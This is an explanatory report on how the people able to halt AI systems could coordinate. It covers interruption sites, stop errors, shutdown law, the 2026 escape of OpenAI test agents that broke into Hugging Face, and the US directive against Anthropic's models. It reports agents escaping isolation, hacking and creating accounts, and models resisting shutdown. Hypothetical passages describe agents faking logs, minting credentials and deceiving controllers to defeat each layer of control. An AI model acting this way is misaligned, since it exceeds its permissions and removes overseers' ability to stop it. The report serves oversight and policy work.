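# Coordinating the people who can shut down AI systems without relying on human-level AI

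## What would a group of shutdown controllers have to do?

A shutdown controller is a person with the authority or the technical means to halt an AI system, alone or with others. Large AI systems tend to have several. The developer that trained the model can withdraw it, a company that built a service on the model can close the service, and the operator of the data centre can disconnect the machines. Often none of them can stop the whole system alone, so if it becomes dangerous they have to act as a group, perhaps across organisations that have never worked together. It is an open question what would make such a group reliable, and whether it could manage without help from AI about as capable as the system it is trying to stop. These questions have no standard name.

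A working stop switch is not enough if nobody presses it, even on a machine much simpler than an AI system. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, on the Boston-area transit system. The steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. About twelve people had walked by before one called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

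This escalator was about as easy to stop as a machine can be. The danger was visible, pressing the button took no expertise, and nobody needed permission. Braddish's *Escalator accident* quotes the transit authority's reminder that anyone may stop an escalator in an emergency. Two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly, then moved on. The authority later ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. In July, the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time the rider ahead pressed the button, as WHDH reported in *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The victim escaped with an injured hand. The two accidents are easier to compare because they happened on the same escalator, but one rescue cannot prove that the campaign worked.

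### From the first warning to the restart

Shutting down an AI system takes more than pressing a button. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, verify it, and convene the people who can act. Those people have to decide what to do, authenticate the order and execute it. Afterwards they have to confirm that the system has halted, keep it off, and decide whether to restart it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives a shorter list that fits most recent response plans: detection, verification, response and recovery, with response covering both containment and removal of the threat. This list closely follows the standard sequence for computer-security incidents. It describes what happens to the AI system, but does not separately name the steps that happen among people (convening, deciding and authenticating), which fall under "response".

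An incident in July 2026 put most of these tasks to the test. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber skills with reduced safeguards, using AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

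OpenAI had the earliest chance to notice the problem. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

Verification took longer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company's own alert came on 19 July, about odd activity inside its research systems that staff at first had no reason to connect with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Until then, OpenAI had kept running the kind of test that produced the attack Hugging Face had fended off.

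OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask about its own data. Each company held part of the evidence, and apparently neither knew it. Convening the group therefore means working out who holds which evidence, as well as getting people on a call. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing for policymakers, lists who owns the means of intervention and how to reach them among the questions behind any shutdown order. The owner may not be the developer. The group may also need to reach people at weekends. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

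The controllers need a trigger, the evidence or measured condition that justifies a stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should set off an emergency response, and recommended that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. Without an agreed trigger, the controllers would have to argue about how much evidence is enough, and whether they have it, while the system keeps running. They also have to choose how drastic a measure to take. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, because broader ones do more collateral damage. How many controllers should have to agree is a separate design problem.

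The group then has to turn its decision into a stop order, an authenticated instruction to halt all or part of a system. Without authentication, an agent can obey an impostor. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Authentication checks can also be dangerous, because if they reject a genuine order in an emergency, the system keeps running.

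Controllers carry out the shutdown order at one or more interruption sites, the points at which people can halt a running system, such as the model, its tools, its servers or its power. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had been using as a message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions (Critch and Krueger, 2020), observes that simply ceasing to act can be extremely unsafe if the system is driving a car or flying an aircraft. People usually want a handoff, in which a human or another system takes over. The goal is a safe state, in which the halted system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. Putting each part in a safe state may not make the whole safe, just as a hospital can spare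 one doctor for a sick day without much risk but cannot spare all of them at once.

Confirming the halt was slow even for a company shutting down its own models. OpenAI states that by 23 July staff had reported that all workloads in the affected model family were shut down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model at the centre of the incident. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which was little used and which the earlier count had missed. Systems left running after a halt can be dangerous. Critch and Krueger compare them to a pilot who takes off while air traffic controllers everywhere are on strike, when a routine act becomes reckless because the system around it has stopped.

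Controllers also have to keep a halted system halted. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat returns everyone to the original situation. OpenAI moved the affected versions into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It then allowed work to resume case by case, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests.

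Controllers would also have to manage restarts, which Perez finds that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect. He describes one orderly example. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after it had trained a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories) to block the method. The condition for restarting therefore matched the reason for stopping. Controllers who see no agreed way to restart a system have a reason to delay stopping it.

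### Missed stops and false stops

The group can make two kinds of error. A missed stop is when it fails to halt a system it should have halted, or halts it too late. A false stop is when it halts a system it should have left running. For any given quality of evidence, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a system is dangerous on one day in a thousand, and a monitor raises the alarm on 99 percent of dangerous days and 1 percent of safe ones. Over a thousand days, it will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, so controllers who act on every alarm will be wrong about ten times for each time they are right. If they demand stronger evidence, they might reduce false stops from ten to about one over the same period, but the monitor might then catch only 80 percent of dangerous days.

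How likely danger must be before controllers stop a system depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *M* the harm from failing to stop a dangerous system, and *F* the harm from stopping a safe one. The expected harm is *pM* if the system keeps running and (1 − *p*)*F* if it is stopped, so stopping is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 99 times as large as *F*, controllers should stop the system when the probability of danger is above 1 percent. In practice, they will rarely have precise figures for *p*, *M* and *F*, and they may disagree about all three.

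Escalators involve the same trade-off. An emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off their feet. Perez notes that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. For ordinary halts, the escalators had a "glide stop" that slowed the steps gently. This suggests that making stops less harmful can ease the trade-off, because controllers need less evidence before acting when *F* is lower. Better evidence can also help by reducing both errors at once.

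For AI, *F* can be very large. Critch and Krueger imagine an AI system that manages a city's electrical grid and defers to a single person on whether to shut it down. Many people could suffer or die if that person chose badly. They also foresee slower damage, where controllers who doubt a shared system, or disagree about whether it is working properly, might halt it so often that it is no longer worth sharing.

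### A question about people

Most of these tasks would remain even if every AI system obeyed every order to stop. Perez documents experiments in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and researchers study the willingness to accept correction as a separate problem, called corrigibility. Critch and Krueger distinguish corrigibility from the design of shutdown procedures. In their account, a corrigible system does not work against its operators once those procedures are ready to execute. Somebody must still execute them, and a fully compliant system will keep running if its controllers cannot agree or the only person with the password is asleep. Resistance makes the group's job harder because it may leave less time and make the evidence less trustworthy.

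The closest thing to an origin for the group's side of the problem is a short passage in the same 2020 survey, where Critch and Krueger consider a single powerful AI system that serves a committee or some other diverse set of overseers. Normally the overseers would understand the system and instruct it. If those channels began to fail, they would need a separate way to shut the system down or override it. The passage doesn't settle who could invoke this fallback. For some systems, perhaps every overseer should have to agree, while for others, perhaps any one of them should be able to order a shutdown alone. Elsewhere in the survey, Critch and Krueger suggest giving each member of a diverse committee the power to start a shutdown, as a check on any one group's appetite for risk. They warn that a malicious actor could abuse this power, and would reserve it for highly secure and trustworthy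 institutions, with some means of revoking it.

### What counts as human-level AI assistance

One of the safety bodies imagined in the survey issues shutdown commands to powerful automated systems. Critch and Krueger say such a body would not strictly need AI itself, though AI could help it process large amounts of data or automate judgements that are costly for people to make at scale. Whether the overseers need AI depends heavily on the kind of AI being considered.

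Simple automation covers timers, fixed thresholds, switches and conventional software whose behaviour people can specify and test in advance. In a chemical plant's automatic shutdown system, for example, sensors track a condition such as pressure, and the system closes valves in a planned order when that condition crosses a set limit. Gruetzemacher offers stock-market trading halts and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors as models for AI.

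A narrow classifier learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers can measure how often it makes mistakes but cannot predict what it will do with every input. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it used classifiers to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A filter like this does only one job, and cannot weigh two conflicting reports or persuade a reluctant official.

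Human-level AI assistance means help from AI that can do that sort of open-ended work about as well as an able person. Hugging Face came close to having such help when it responded to a break-in in July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI triage of the company's security data first flagged the break-in. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours, where the usual methods would have taken days.

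In 2020, human-level AI was not available, so a group of controllers had to work without it. Deployed models now do much skilled work, so the group can choose whether to use them, and working without them takes longer. Relying on them is risky because the assistant may be about as capable as the system under suspicion, or even a copy of it. The assistant may also be unavailable when the group needs it. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion, it first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, which it ran on its own machines. This one incident does not settle whether controllers need this kind of help at all to stop a system. Much of the analysis at Hugging Face went into working out what the intruder had done,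 and deciding to cut an intruder off may require much less.

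## Where can a running AI system be stopped?

An AI agent has two main parts: a model and a computer program that runs it. The model only produces output. When it writes a request to send an email or pay an invoice, the program carries out the request, using passwords and digital keys supplied by its owner. Perez points out that the program is conventional software, so people can stop it by conventional means, such as revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. None of these measures requires advanced AI. Coordinating them is difficult because the model and the program usually run on different companies' machines and act on systems that belong to still other companies.

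Perez identifies six places where an AI agent can be interrupted: the model, the interfaces through which its program uses tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips in those servers, and the power supply. He does not claim the list is complete. Stopping an agent at any one of these places leaves something running.

### One agent, six sites

Suppose a chain of clinics uses an agent to buy medicines, and one morning a fault makes it order far more than the clinics can use. By noon it has sent 40 orders. It has paid for 25 of them, and the clinics' bank holds instructions to pay for the other 15 at six that evening. The program also has a list of ten more purchases that the model has written out but the program hasn't sent. The clinics could try each of the six sites on its own.

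**The model.** The company that provides the model can stop it from producing output, for example by refusing all requests from the clinics' account. The model then plans no new purchases, but the program still has ten on its list and can send them without the model.

The clinics themselves control the agent's **interfaces to tools**, and can revoke its key to the ordering system. Perez warns that a program that loses one tool may retry, substitute another, or route the task some other way. If this agent can still send email, it might write to the suppliers directly, so the clinics would need to revoke everything it could use to place an order. Revoking its access to the bank would prevent new payment instructions but would not cancel the 15 the bank has already accepted.

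The clinics can shut down **the program's server**, and so can the cloud company that rents it to them. This stops the program before it sends the ten remaining orders, and leaves the model available to its other users. However, the program can start again. Many companies use software that automatically restarts a failed program on another machine, and a technician who has not heard about the shutdown might mistake it for an outage and restart the program.

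**The model's servers.** The model's provider can also shut down the servers that run the model. This is much more drastic than refusing one account, because the same servers may be handling requests from many customers. The program keeps running, and its latest requests to tools have already been sent. If the clinics had set it up to use a second company's model whenever the first was unavailable, it would switch to that model and keep buying.

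**The chips.** Perez lists chip makers and regulators as the usual controllers here, but they mostly control who can obtain chips. Export controls govern purchases, so they cannot halt an agent running on chips that somebody already has. Some researchers have proposed chips with default-off authorisation, which would stop working unless someone renewed their permission to run. Without this feature, the clinics would depend on the data centre's operator to disconnect the chips their agent is using.

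**The power supply.** The data centre or the electricity company can cut the power, which stops every machine that depends on it, including many unrelated to the clinics. If the model and the program are in different buildings, cutting power to one leaves the other running. A sudden cut may also destroy or corrupt the logs, and the clinics need those to work out which orders to cancel.

Even if the clinics did all six of these things at noon, they would still have 40 orders with suppliers and 25 completed payments, and the bank would still send 15 more payments at six. Perez calls such effects the blind spot of stopping. Messages, purchases and changed records remain after a halt at every site because they are now in other people's systems. The clinics therefore have to call the bank before six and the suppliers before the orders ship, although neither controls the agent.

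The 15 payments can be cancelled only because the bank happened to be holding them. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay before certain actions become irreversible. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a computer would keep deleted files recoverable for a set period. He would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, and make exceptions where waiting could itself be dangerous, as with an urgent order of medicine. Such a delay needs only a timer and a person who checks what is waiting. It would do little about harm that builds up from thousands of small actions, each too minor to be worth holding.

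Even this simple case involves a model provider, a cloud company, a data centre, an electricity company, a bank and the suppliers for 40 orders. Perez adds that control can be split within a single site, so that the parties can make a halt last only by acting together.

### Narrow and broad stops

At each site, controllers also have to choose how much to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that every level has both precise and blunt interventions. At the network level, for instance, engineers can block a single address or cut the connections between many. At the physical infrastructure level, they can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The table applies the same distinction to the clinics' agent.

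| Site | A narrow stop | A broad stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Refuse requests from the clinics' account | Withdraw the model from every customer |
| Interfaces to tools | Revoke the key to the ordering system | Revoke every key the agent holds |
| Program's server | End the agent's program | Suspend everything the clinics run with that cloud company |
| Model's servers | Take one group of servers out of use | Shut down every server that runs the model |
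| Chips | Disconnect the chips running the agent | Disconnect every chip in the data centre |
| Power supply | Switch off one rack of machines | Cut power to the whole data centre |

Narrow stops do less collateral damage, but controllers need to know more to use them. For example, they must know which account to block before they can refuse its requests. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not single out foreign users. A group that cannot pinpoint the dangerous activity must likewise choose between stopping too much and waiting until it knows more.

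The right combination also depends on what has gone wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge. A provider could filter the address the criminal connects from or restrict his access. The escaped agent may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination, because there is no customer account to close. In July, the developer did not know that the agents were its own.

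### Tracing agents to their owner

Hugging Face stopped a break-in by AI agents before anyone knew where the agents came from. The Standard's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It didn't need to identify the attacker, because it was acting on its own systems. The target of an agent's actions can often refuse them without knowing anything about the agent, as the clinics' suppliers could when they received a suspicious order.

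But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out. OpenAI controlled the models, the programs and the servers, and could have stopped the agents at any time had it known what they were doing. The agents had also set up a base in a coding environment that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, as Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. Closing that environment would have taken away their base but left the models running at OpenAI.

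The agents' base at Modal may help explain why tracing them took so long. Hugging Face saw activity coming from another company's cloud service and could not tell which model was behind it. In its disclosure on 16 July, it was still unsure whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one with downloadable weights. The two cases call for different responses, because a commercial provider can refuse to serve its model but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

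OpenAI had better evidence but did not connect it. One of its teams had noticed as early as late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The tests also ran without OpenAI's usual systems for automatically reviewing and blocking risky activity. When the attack came, the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that it often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the volume of output. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

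OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by accident on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found, and Hugging Face replied that they had already been revoked. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), that reply made OpenAI realise that both companies were looking at the same incident.

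Simple software can match one list of credentials against another. If Hugging Face had had a confidential way to send its list to the large AI developers on 16 July, each could have searched its own records. This might have saved several days, provided the developers knew which records to search. Both sides would still have had to investigate, since Hugging Face first had to find out which credentials the agents had taken. But a shared contact list and an agreed format for such requests, neither of which requires AI, would have helped with the most obvious failure.

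The incident also led Perez to add a site to his six, the shared store of software components through which the agents had been cooperating. Closing this store makes it harder for agents to share information, but each agent keeps running with the information it already has, so OpenAI had to shut down the models as well as the repositories. OpenAI has since said it is centralising its response to incidents.

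### Cutting the electricity

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether the United States could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly and lawfully, and that disconnecting a facility from the grid is at best a weak backstop.

Their white paper lists six steps for responding and puts disconnecting grid power last, because it costs the most and is the least precise. The first step is detection. In the second, the developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network and revokes its credentials. In the third and fourth, the developer shuts down the model or the data centre's operator shuts down the facility. In the fifth, the authorities compel the firms that carry internet traffic and the exchanges where networks meet to cut the facility's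 network connections. If the authorities overlook a single route, the system remains connected.

The higher rungs matter only if the lower ones fail, and Colgan and colleagues describe how that could happen. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments from them. The developer cannot shut it down because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Revoking the agent's credentials also fails because it has created new ones under the firm's billing account and nobody has a full list. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent has been sending it false logs.

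This agent is dangerous, and somebody could in principle find the machines it runs on. Colgan and colleagues chose such a middling case because they think officials might ignore legal obstacles in a true civilisational emergency.

Officials would first have to find the hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a dangerous agent are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than those that could have trained it. A government with a list of the largest training centres may therefore still not know where to look. Some agents may also be able to set themselves up on other machines. If an agent can do this faster than people can detect it and issue an order, Colgan and colleagues consider cutting the power unlikely to work.

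Data centres install batteries and generators so that a grid failure will not interrupt their customers, and this equipment also works when someone cuts the grid connection deliberately. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Staff could switch off the backup supply too, but an operator willing to do that could shut down the machines directly, without involving the electricity company. People are therefore most likely to consider cutting the grid connection when the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, which is also when the generators are most likely to stay on. Generators eventually run out of fuel, so cutting the grid connection and blocking fuel deliveries could work in time, but this would be of little use against an agent that does its damage in hours.

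Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if the private firms will not act. A court order could overcome an operator's refusal to close its facility, though getting one takes time. They think current policy proposals do not solve this problem because the proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

The responses on this ladder may also fail together. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons the earlier responses might not work: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned its own credentials and monitoring against its operators, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or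 misleads several controllers or safeguards at once. If the same false logs can convince people on every rung that nothing is wrong, the six rungs provide much less protection than six independent safeguards would.

Unlike most other places to stop an AI system, a physical power switch works the same way whatever software is running, and an agent's arguments cannot keep a circuit breaker closed. This matters most where the controllers know which building to go to, have someone inside it, and can disconnect the generators as well as the grid. A developer could arrange all of that in advance for its own data centres, but doing so is much harder for leased machines in a building that other firms share.

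### The order of a shutdown

Even controllers who can reach every site need to decide where to start. Perez compares the problem to halting a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the disaster operators are trying to prevent. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials in balance. Cutting the power or closing the wrong valve first may start a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so engineers plan the sequence beforehand and trained operators follow written procedures.

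A plant also has several layers of protection in case one fails. An operator responds to an alarm, automatic equipment shuts the process down if that is not enough, and relief valves and physical containment limit the harm if both fail. In a common design, losing power or a control signal moves the plant towards its safe state. An AI agent does not have this property by default, so when the clinics' agent loses power, its payments stay as they were.

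Machinery standards distinguish cutting power immediately from bringing a machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power. The clinics might begin a controlled stop by asking the bank to hold the 15 payments while someone revokes all of the agent's keys. They could then copy the logs, shut down the program, disable anything that might restart it, and ask the provider to refuse requests from the account. Copying the logs before revoking the keys would let the agent send about five more orders if it sends one every two minutes and the copying takes ten. If the clinics shut down the server before copying the logs, they may lose the record of what they have to undo.

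This careful approach assumes that the agent will not react. An agent that resists might use the time between steps to find another tool or move to another machine. Against such an agent, the controllers would do better to cut everything at once and accept losing some records. That is harder to organise because people in several companies must act at the same moment, and they would need to agree beforehand which signs of resistance justify abandoning the controlled stop.

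The equipment that performs the sequence must also be out of the agent's reach. Perez recalls that in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that was designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Attackers can target a safety system that runs on software, and a capable agent might do the same.

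AI systems are harder to stop safely when they depend on one another. Critch and Krueger warned that parts that are safe to halt individually may be unsafe to halt together. For example, two hospitals might use agents to direct ambulances, with each agent passing its calls to the other when it shuts down. Either hospital can test this and find that it works. But if both agents run on the same developer's model, an order to stop that model halts them at the same time, and neither can take the other's calls.

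Stopping only some of the systems can be just as bad. The clinics might have a second agent that checks every order and cancels duplicates. If the controllers halt the checker first, the faulty buyer keeps placing orders that nothing checks. They should halt the buyer first and keep the checker running as long as there are orders left to cancel. If they suspect the same fault affects both agents, they cannot rely on the checker, and a person has to take over its work.

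People and services that depend on a system may also need help after it stops. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, whose capacity returns only over several days. Such a loss of capacity is plausible, since a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026. The controllers' safe state therefore has to include a supply of water, and somebody must be arranging it while others are still dealing with the agent.

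Railways have long managed stops across a network. When a passenger pulls an alarm, it has to reach the driver, the driver's response has to fit with the signalling, and controllers have to account for nearby trains. Railways can coordinate this because they have rulebooks that set out who does what and a control room where staff can see the line. AI systems have no equivalent yet. None of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed provides for halting a system at several sites at once or specifies the order in which to carry out a stop.

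Perez proposes that every party whose cooperation is needed to stop a system agree to an interruption plan before the system goes into use. Such a plan could settle much of the sequence while there is time to argue about it, leaving the controllers fewer decisions to make in an emergency. But a plan for one system is not enough if other systems rely on it. Each hospital in the ambulance example could have a sound plan, and only someone who read the two plans together would see the flaw.

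## Who may order a shutdown, within a country and between rivals?

An interruption plan also has to specify who has the authority to order a shutdown. In June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model off the market in about a day, using a law that Congress wrote to control exports.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. A small group of organisations that defend computer systems received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Two evenings later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to say its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

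An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats the 90 minutes as the deadline for obeying that order, but that deadline seems to have been set in the earlier call. Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable a short greeting every minute, and it received its first error message at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived.

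The letter came from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security can privately inform a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

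It was also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the technology. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The government could answer that a rival might train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, but the essay points out that export rules don't treat ordinary software as a release of its source code just because someone could laboriously reconstruct that code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

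The two sides also disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, thought the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. The government published no comparable evidence.

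The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own risk assessment. He said no other department had reviewed the letter, because the law didn't require it (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic was right, this was a disruptive false stop. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to check for internal tools and products that called the withdrawn models, since these might stop working even at firms with no foreign staff.

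Restoring access took about two and a half weeks of negotiation. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was publicly available again the next day. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also flagged more harmless requests. The company promised the government early access to future models and prompt warning of serious bypasses.

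The coordination behind the stop was fairly impressive. One company warned the government, which passed the warning to Anthropic, and Anthropic halted two models the same day. None of this needed a new law or help from advanced AI. It worked partly because Anthropic controlled access to both models and chose to obey an order that it disputed.

### What existing laws allow

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully explains what to preserve or when the system may run again. The United States has no federal law on stopping AI. An executive order on AI from early June 2026 does not specify who may halt a deployed model, and it explicitly does not authorise mandatory approval before release.

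Other countries divide the authority in different ways.

| Provision | Who may order a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system, which must suspend its own use | It has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national market surveillance authority | It finds that a risky system breaks the Act's rules |
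| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | It considers a restriction, withdrawal or recall necessary and appropriate |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of a central government agency | There is urgent danger to someone's life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The competent state authority | A serious incident has occurred |

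Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure, be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Perez points out that a requirement like this does not specify who should press the button, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts.

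The ordinary procedure under Article 79 suits a faulty product better than an emergency. The authority evaluates the system and gives the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority imposes its own ban only if the company fails to act, and other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. Under Article 93, the Commission may begin with a dialogue in which the company can offer binding commitments. A company that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Any large developer should take that risk seriously, but the developer still has to carry out the stop.

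Korea's law is closer to an emergency power, because an agency head can ask for an immediate shutdown and the company must comply unless it has a justified reason not to. That exception protects hospitals and others that cannot safely stop at once, but it also lets a reluctant company dispute the request while the danger continues. Vietnam's law first requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. If they don't, the authorities can demand a suspension.

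American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. Neither state gives an official the power to halt a running model. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting, focused on deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and advocates of stricter rules want it to cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. That break-in lasted three days, so a report filed on day 15 would have helped only with the investigation.

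This leaves much of the authority with the companies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group advises leadership on whether safeguards are sufficient, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Such arrangements can be quick, and the people involved know the system well. But they mainly govern decisions about developing and releasing models, and a company can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

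More legal authority would help with some kinds of harm more than others. Perez had two language models from different developers independently code about 1,400 reported incidents, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical capacity to stop the system for physical harms and AI agents. These are judgements about what might have happened, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, they suggest that an official with a new power to stop agents may find that nobody can carry out the order.

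### The bills of 2026

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is meant to provide both the authority and the technical capacity for a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would cover an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

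Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely. The bill also asks officials to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The company, not the government, would carry out the order, according to Anadolu Agency, and officials would check its compliance through audits, operating data and inspections.

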